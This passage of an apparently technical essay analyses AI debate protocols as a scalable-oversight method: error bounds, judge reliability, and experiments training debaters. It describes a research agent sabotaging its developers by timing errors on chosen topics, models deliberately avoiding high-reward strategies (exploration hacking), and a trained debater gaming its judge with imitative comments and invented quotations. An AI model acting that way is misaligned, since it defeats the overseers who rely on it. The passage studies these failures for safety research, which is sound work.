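The two counts also measure different things. In an ordinary debate, one loss at a leaf proves that Alice gave a false answer. In prover-estimator debate, she gains or loses some amount every time, so the trainer has to compare averages. With ρ = 4 and three levels, honesty earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004. Suppose a dishonest Alice always ends at leaves that Bob considers 50% likely, gaining or losing 0.5 each time. After 256 debates, her average can still easily be 0.03 above or below zero. Reducing that typical error to 0.004 takes about 16,000 debates. In the worst case, the number of debates needed to measure the average reliably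 therefore grows with the square of ρ^d. Even small errors by the judge could also hide such a small difference, and Lechner and colleagues found that learning through debate can be disproportionately sensitive to unreliable feedback.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that his estimates keep up with her current strategy. A trainer could get those estimates from a language model by sampling it repeatedly or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". The theory doesn't guarantee that training will converge, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that models they trained on such games settled into degenerate strategies.

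### What Bob has to pay

Bob's size is limited but can still be very large. For q sub-claims, he has to keep 2^q probabilities, one for each combination of answers. His estimates need up to about 2^q/δ² corrections, each involving all 2^q probabilities. Writing out the distribution adds another factor of 2^q, and each test takes work proportional to q × n, where n is the length of the question. Multiplying these factors gives a size of up to about q × 2^(3q) × n/δ².

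To keep Alice's total gain below η over d levels, δ must be about η/(2d + 1), which turns the cost into

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²).

This counts the gates in a circuit where each gate may call on one of Alice's abilities.

The allowance η depends on how often Alice may be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium if η = ε/ρ^(d+1). Substituting this gives

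O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² × ρ^(2(d+1))/ε²).

The table compares two trees with 729 leaves each, using two-thirds majorities and ε = 0.01, for an accuracy above 95%. The last row omits n and the constant hidden by the O notation.

| | q = 3, d = 6 | q = 9, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations per step, 2^q | 8 | 512 |
| 2^(3q) | 512 | 134,217,728 |
| ρ at each step | 2 | 3 |
| ρ^(2(d+1)) | 16,384 | 6,561 |
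| Size of Bob's circuit | about 9 × 10^12 | about 7 × 10^17 |

Both numbers are far too large for trees with only 729 leaves, which the debaters could simply write out. The comparison is meant for much larger trees, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect less work than writing out the tree if ρ is far below q. In the formula, each extra level multiplies these numbers by ρ² and the number of leaves by q, so the more exact condition is that ρ² is less than q. Neither column of the table meets this condition, but unanimous votes do, since ρ² is 2.25 for three sub-claims and 3.24 for nine.

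Widening the steps quickly becomes impossible, because the formula for Bob's computation contains 2^(3q). For a vote over 99 studies, Bob would have to handle 2^99 combinations, or about 6 × 10^29. These figures come from an upper bound, so a Bob that needs less computation may exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much less he could need.

### Compared with FBS debate

The same studies aren't a problem for FBS debate, where Bob only has to find the weights for a majority vote. He also doesn't need to be as capable as Alice, because the detection rate Li and colleagues prove holds even when she is much stronger.

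Because the guarantee is about averages, Alice can beat it on a single expense account without being honest. Suppose she always picks the third entry, and in one account that entry is correct. She gains 0.1 every time she debates that account, which is more than the 0.06 that honesty guarantees. Her losses come from other accounts, where the third entry is the wrong one. Repeating the debate about the first account therefore doesn't expose her, whereas in FBS debate she would eventually lose.

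In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary but hadn't proved it. Three months later, Li and three colleagues, who had all worked on the July revision, gave a guarantee that holds for each question and covers the same class of stable problems.

The protocols also make honesty an equilibrium in different senses. In FBS debate, honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice, meaning she can't do better whatever Bob does. In prover-estimator debate, it is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first to the strategy that works best for her given Bob's best reply. An honest Alice succeeds against any Bob, but she has to go first because the proof constructs Bob's estimates only once her strategy is fixed. Estimates that were good enough before may fail if she later steers debates towards foreign entries instead of domestic ones.

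The equilibrium theorem also has strict conditions. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, at most one question in 25,600 may lack a stable argument, and at most one in 25,600 may have sub-claims Alice can't answer. The debaters must be so close to equilibrium that neither could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing strategy.

Prover-estimator debate has an advantage when Bob has useful suspicions, because he can express them as probabilities that immediately count against Alice. If he instead follows the FBS weights, he ignores everything he knows about the subject.

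### From a bound on errors to a safety case

A bound on the share of false answers is useful if the system's users can tolerate a few. Buhl and colleagues built on this in 2025 by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the operators then reset the data centre. The developers train the agent through debate before and during this work.

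The argument rests on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
- Near an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate during use below a slightly higher limit.
- An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't set a number for the error rate, which depends on how many actions the agent takes and on the number of bad actions it would need for effective sabotage, which they call Z. They cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it could. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and Z is 20. An error rate of 0.2% would give 20 bad actions on average. At 0.1%, the average is 10, and if errors occurred independently, about 0.3% of runs would have 20 or more.

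An accuracy of 99.9% requires ε = 0.0002, which makes the conditions of the equilibrium theorem much harder to meet. The bound on Bob's computation is 2,500 times larger than with ε = 0.01. With ρ = 4 and three levels, at most one question in 1.28 million may lack a stable argument.

A deceptive agent could also concentrate its errors in a few runs. If it sabotaged every action in one run out of a thousand and none in the others, its average error rate would be only 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to stop runs from coordinating, but an agent could still decide when to sabotage based on something in the question, such as the research topic. Frequent retraining would limit the damage if the debates exposed the bad actions. A guarantee for each question, like the one in FBS debate, suits this part of the case better than an average error rate does.

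They treat instability as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because a question without a stable argument should get no answer. In the revised protocol, Alice still gives an answer, but soundness limits what she can earn from false ones. The developers have to notice that her average reward is too low and decline to use the system, but that average doesn't show which answers lack a stable argument.

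The case has other gaps. Alice could use one word in two senses in different sub-claims, which cross-examination would expose but prover-estimator debate doesn't penalize. The claim that training reaches an equilibrium also fails if the models deliberately avoid strategies that would earn high rewards, a problem called exploration hacking. For example, if Bob never tries a winning objection, he never learns to use it. One proposed check is to hold Alice's strategy fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward falls sharply, the earlier training missed a better strategy for Bob. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and in the forum version of the sketch, UK AISI strongly expects this to require new methods for examining the models' internals.

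## Judges who make mistakes, and what experiments show

A safety case based on debate also needs a judge who is reliable at the leaves. In FBS debate, one loss at a leaf proves that Alice gave a false answer, but only because the theory assumes the judge never errs. If the judge sometimes errs, honest debaters can lose too, so a single loss no longer proves that an answer was false.

### What an unreliable judge costs

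Suppose the judge answers a leaf question wrongly with probability e, independently each time. An honest Alice has answered the leaf correctly, so she loses only when the judge errs, which happens in a fraction e of her debates. Let p be the probability that a dishonest Alice ends up defending a false answer at the leaf. She loses there unless the judge errs. At any other leaf, she loses only if the judge errs. So

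P(a dishonest Alice loses) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Li and colleagues prove that if she passes every check on the way down, p is at least ρ^(−d). Failing a check can only make her lose more often, so if e is below 1/2, she loses at a rate of at least e + (1 − 2e)ρ^(−d).

In the tree with three levels of 66-of-99 majorities, ρ^d is about 58.5. With a 5% error rate, an honest Alice loses 5% of her debates, and a dishonest Alice loses at least 6.5%. One loss raises the probability that Alice is dishonest from 50% to only 57%.

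The judge has to run many debates and count how often Alice loses. Over 5,000 debates, an honest Alice loses about 250 times on average, and a dishonest one at least 327 times. If the judge calls her dishonest when she loses more than 286 debates, the verdict is wrong about 1% of the time, whether she is honest or not. The table gives the number of debates needed for other error rates. All the figures on judge error before the experiments, including these, are calculated from the theorem.

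| Judge's error rate | Honest Alice loses | Dishonest Alice loses at least | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 268 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.7% | about 1,300 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.5% | about 5,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.4% | about 11,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 21.0% | about 34,000 |

When e is well above ρ^(−d), the count grows with the square of ρ^d. The two loss rates differ by (1 − 2e)ρ^(−d), while chance shifts the share of losses in N debates by about √(e(1 − e)/N). To keep both error rates at 1%, the difference has to be about 4.65 times this random variation, which gives

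N ≈ 21.6 × ρ^(2d) × e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)².

Adding a fourth level of the same kind raises the number of debates from about 5,000 to about 68,000. With a perfect judge, the number would rise only from 268 to about 1,040.

The judge also has to know e accurately. If the real error rate is 6.5% and everyone believes it is 5%, an honest Alice loses exactly as often as they expect a dishonest one to lose. A trainer can estimate e by giving the judge questions with known answers, but telling 5% from 6.5% this way also takes thousands of questions.

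### Asking again, and knowing when to stop

Most of this problem disappears if other judges check the leaves where Alice lost. Suppose each judge errs independently 5% of the time, and Alice loses a debate only if four judges in a row contradict her. An honest Alice then loses one debate in 160,000. A dishonest Alice still loses at least 1.4% of debates, because four judges are all right about a false leaf 81% of the time.

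The judges can now call Alice dishonest as soon as she loses once. After 329 debates, they have a 99% chance of having caught a dishonest Alice and a 0.2% chance of having wrongly accused an honest one. Since she wins most debates at the first judgment, the 329 debates take only about 360 judgments on average, compared with about 5,000 without re-judging.

The number of debates doesn't have to be fixed in advance either. In a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, an observer decides after each result whether to stop. After each debate, the judge adds to a running score the logarithm of how many times likelier the result is if Alice is dishonest than if she is honest. Without re-judging, a loss adds ln(6.54/5), or about 0.27, and a win subtracts about 0.016, so one loss cancels about 16 wins. The judge calls her dishonest if the score reaches ln 99, or about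 4.6, and honest if it falls to −4.6.

This keeps both error rates at about 1% and takes around 2,000 debates on average instead of 5,000. With re-judging, a loss that four judges confirm adds 7.7 to the score, so the judges can stop immediately. They catch a dishonest Alice after about 71 debates on average and clear an honest one after about 330.

### Errors that judges share

A second judge helps only if they don't repeat the first judge's mistake. Suppose every judge gets the same 1% of leaf questions wrong. An honest Alice then still loses 1% of her debates no matter how many judges review her losses, so distinguishing her from a dishonest Alice takes at least the 1,300 debates in the table.

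A dishonest Alice can also exploit such errors. If she answers every leaf as the judges would, whether they are right or wrong, she never loses at a leaf, and running more debates can't expose her. This works only if the judges' shared errors are enough to support her false conclusion, which takes at least 17³ = 4,913 leaves in the majority tree but only one in an AND tree. A limit on sensitivity therefore also protects against a judge with a few isolated blind spots, but not against a misconception that affects thousands of leaves.

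Shared errors are common among language models. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small models as judges of whether an answer is correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Three equally accurate judges with independent errors would reach about 97% by majority vote. But the best of ten three-judge juries reached only 89.61%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

People also share weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates that the researchers had selected because manipulative styles of argument swayed a language model. The same styles moved the people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

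### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from experiments where the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't. In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters revealed pixels of an image to a judge with a limited view, and the judge classified images more accurately as a result. Later studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge saw only their arguments and, in some studies, supporting quotations that the judge knew were genuine.

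The results depended on who was debating and for how long. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer the questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. They reported that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4.

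Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also obtained gains with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters generated 16 versions of an argument and used the best one. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, and human judges did better than language models under every protocol.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters finding evidence in text hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without hidden texts. Without them, debate helped little compared with letting the judge answer directly, and it could make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters or were copies of the same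 model. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

That condition is easy to meet when Bob has read a text that the judge hasn't, but much harder when Alice's argument is obfuscated, because Bob can't find the flaw either. FBS debate is meant to work even when Bob can't find the flaw, but none of these experiments used a Bob who draws claims at random according to their weights.

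### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on questions where no text was hidden. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

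In the main condition, participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore corrected more people than it misled, but their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it.

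If people were this unreliable about the leaves of the majority tree, e would be about 42%, and distinguishing an honest Alice from a dishonest one would take around 780,000 debates. This number is too high for a well-built tree, because its leaves should be far easier to judge than a whole debate on an unfamiliar subject. But it shows why the protocol has to break a debate down into claims that people can judge reliably.

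Language models gave mixed results as judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that many of the models already knew the facts, so the debates gave them little new information, whereas a judge in a hidden-text experiment has to get nearly everything from the debaters. They also suspect that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat, but not overwhelmingly, more capable than the judge, though they didn't vary this gap directly.

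The study also tested whether several judges are better than one. When groups of people voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Panels of language models did no better when they grew from three judges to seven. Discussion lowered the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this again could be chance. It raised the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. The varied judges had different personas as well as different underlying models, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

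In some panels, Carro and colleagues told most of the judges to start from the false belief, and voting preserved that majority's error. Voudouris and colleagues had predicted from theory that this would happen in juries with shared biases.

### Leaving a debate undecided

A judge could also decline to give a verdict when unsure. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were correct, counting those from the main condition and those from the discussion groups before they talked. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of all verdicts.

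The formula for N suggests that discarding nearly three quarters of the verdicts could reduce the total number of debates the judge needs. The number of decided debates needed is proportional to e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)², which is about 4.6 at an error rate of 38.7% and 0.75 at 25%. Because only 27.6% of debates are decided at the lower error rate, 0.75 must be divided by 0.276, which gives about 2.7, or about 40% fewer debates in total. This calculation treats verdicts on whole debates as if they were verdicts on leaves, and it assumes that judges are equally likely to abstain whether Alice is honest or not.

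A dishonest Alice might prefer the judge to be unsure. If she can make the judge abstain whenever a debate reaches one of her false answers, the judge learns nothing about those answers from the remaining debates. The rules would therefore have to treat an unusual number of undecided debates as evidence of dishonesty, or send the undecided leaves to someone else.

### More rounds about the same claim

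In a decomposition tree, each extra level moves the debate to a smaller claim. In experiments, the debaters usually spend extra rounds still arguing about the original claim, and the benefit of adding rounds tends to run out quickly.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a clear example from a system in which debating models help grade whether an AI's responses are safe. Agreement with the benchmark's labels changed as follows, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

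| Rounds of debate | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.72 |

One round produced most of the improvement. The task was to grade responses, not to expose a debater defending a false answer, so the numbers are only weak evidence of how quickly a judge can detect a lie.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, set honest and dishonest debaters against each other on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. Results did not differ significantly between two-turn and four-turn debates. They note that, under the original theory, longer debates should help only with harder classes of problem, so the questions may have been too easy for the extra turns to matter.

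### Accuracy and detection

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever it said would therefore score over 90% without detecting any lies.

They instead measure how much better an AI does by defending the true answer than the false one. If the judge gives a truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the difference in their logarithmic scores is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, the difference is zero. The difference was larger for debate than for any other method they tested, including consultancy. The experiment used only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and they describe it as a small demonstration.

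Of the measures here, this one is closest to the gap between the loss rates e and e + (1 − 2e)ρ^(−d). The hidden-text studies and the work by Carro and colleagues report final accuracy, which is how often the judge ends up with the right answer. When one debater defends each answer, final accuracy is also how often the debater with the false answer loses. But it includes judges who already knew the answer, and it doesn't show whether anyone found a false sub-claim or how many judgments that took.

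### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Judging is harder when training rewards a debater for winning, because the debater can then learn the judge's errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and kept the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

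In the version without an opponent, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned, among other tricks, to insert comments that imitated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete. Averaging eight votes reduced random variation, but it couldn't remove a weakness that all eight shared.

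In the debate version, Bob read Alice's solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted, and he received the share of votes that Alice lost. The judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones stayed stable for much longer than without Bob. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward was based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the small difference in peaks less important than debate's success in keeping accuracy near its peak. This matters because a trainer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

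Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words stopped him from dominating, though it may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors.

Giving Alice an extra turn to answer Bob made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge and the extra turn, Alice's answers were almost as accurate as with the standard judge and no extra turn. The debaters hadn't become more truthful, though. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she answered with capital letters and accusations.

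Leaving debates undecided by allowing draws did no better than training without Bob in preliminary tests. When the researchers trained Bob separately with the correct answers, he could learn to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This means that a debater who can find the flaw may still not win with a judge like this.

In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way, with less encouraging results. Alice became more accurate, but Bob learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Wells and colleagues' use of easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training.

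Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single number that combines right and wrong verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers. The coefficient partly reflects how well the judge detects false answers, but it isn't a detection rate because it doesn't show separately how often honest and dishonest debaters lose. Their debates also had no tree. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, which may require solving the problem again even after Bob has found a flaw in the reasoning.

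### Training the prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou used a tree in their experiment on prover-estimator debate, where Bob gives probabilities and Alice tries to show they are wrong. They turned QuALITY questions into claims that a particular answer was correct. At the bottom of the tree, stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge, checking each leaf several times and taking a majority vote.

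Both debaters started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a tiny model by current standards. The researchers trained them for up to 100 rounds, updating Bob every round and Alice every fifth. Alice earned rewards for finding mistakes in Bob's probabilities and for reaching correct answers. Bob's score was the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for always saying 50%. In the theory, by contrast, Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's.

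Neither debater clearly learned to play. Bob's Brier score varied widely from round to round without steadily improving, and his accuracy hovered around 60%. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from that of the initial model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. The largest version took four days to run 120 rounds.

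A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version suggests why. Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob put the probability of each near 50%. An estimate of 50% can be right if neither debater can assess a claim, but here Bob could read the whole passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn when trained in small steps. The theory assumes that Bob can produce good probabilities, that Alice can find and exploit his mistakes, and that the answers at the leaves are reliable. In their experiment, failures of these assumptions made each other worse. The stronger models struggled to judge incoherent sub-claims, their inconsistent verdicts gave Bob a poor signal to learn from, and his erratic estimates gave Alice nothing consistent to exploit.

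Guan and Hou call the failures structural, not a result of the models' size. That is hard to establish with models that couldn't write relevant sub-claims, and they list small models and shallow trees among the limits of their work. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They propose fixing the leaf judgments first, then training Bob alone on a set of coherent sub-claims, and only then training both debaters together.

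Guan and Hou tested stability in practice by checking whether sub-claims stayed relevant to the claim above, which is different from measuring how many errors can occur without changing the conclusion. None of these experiments reports a value of ρ for real arguments. Computing ρ requires an explicit aggregator and Alice's answer to every sub-claim, and free-text debates usually include neither.
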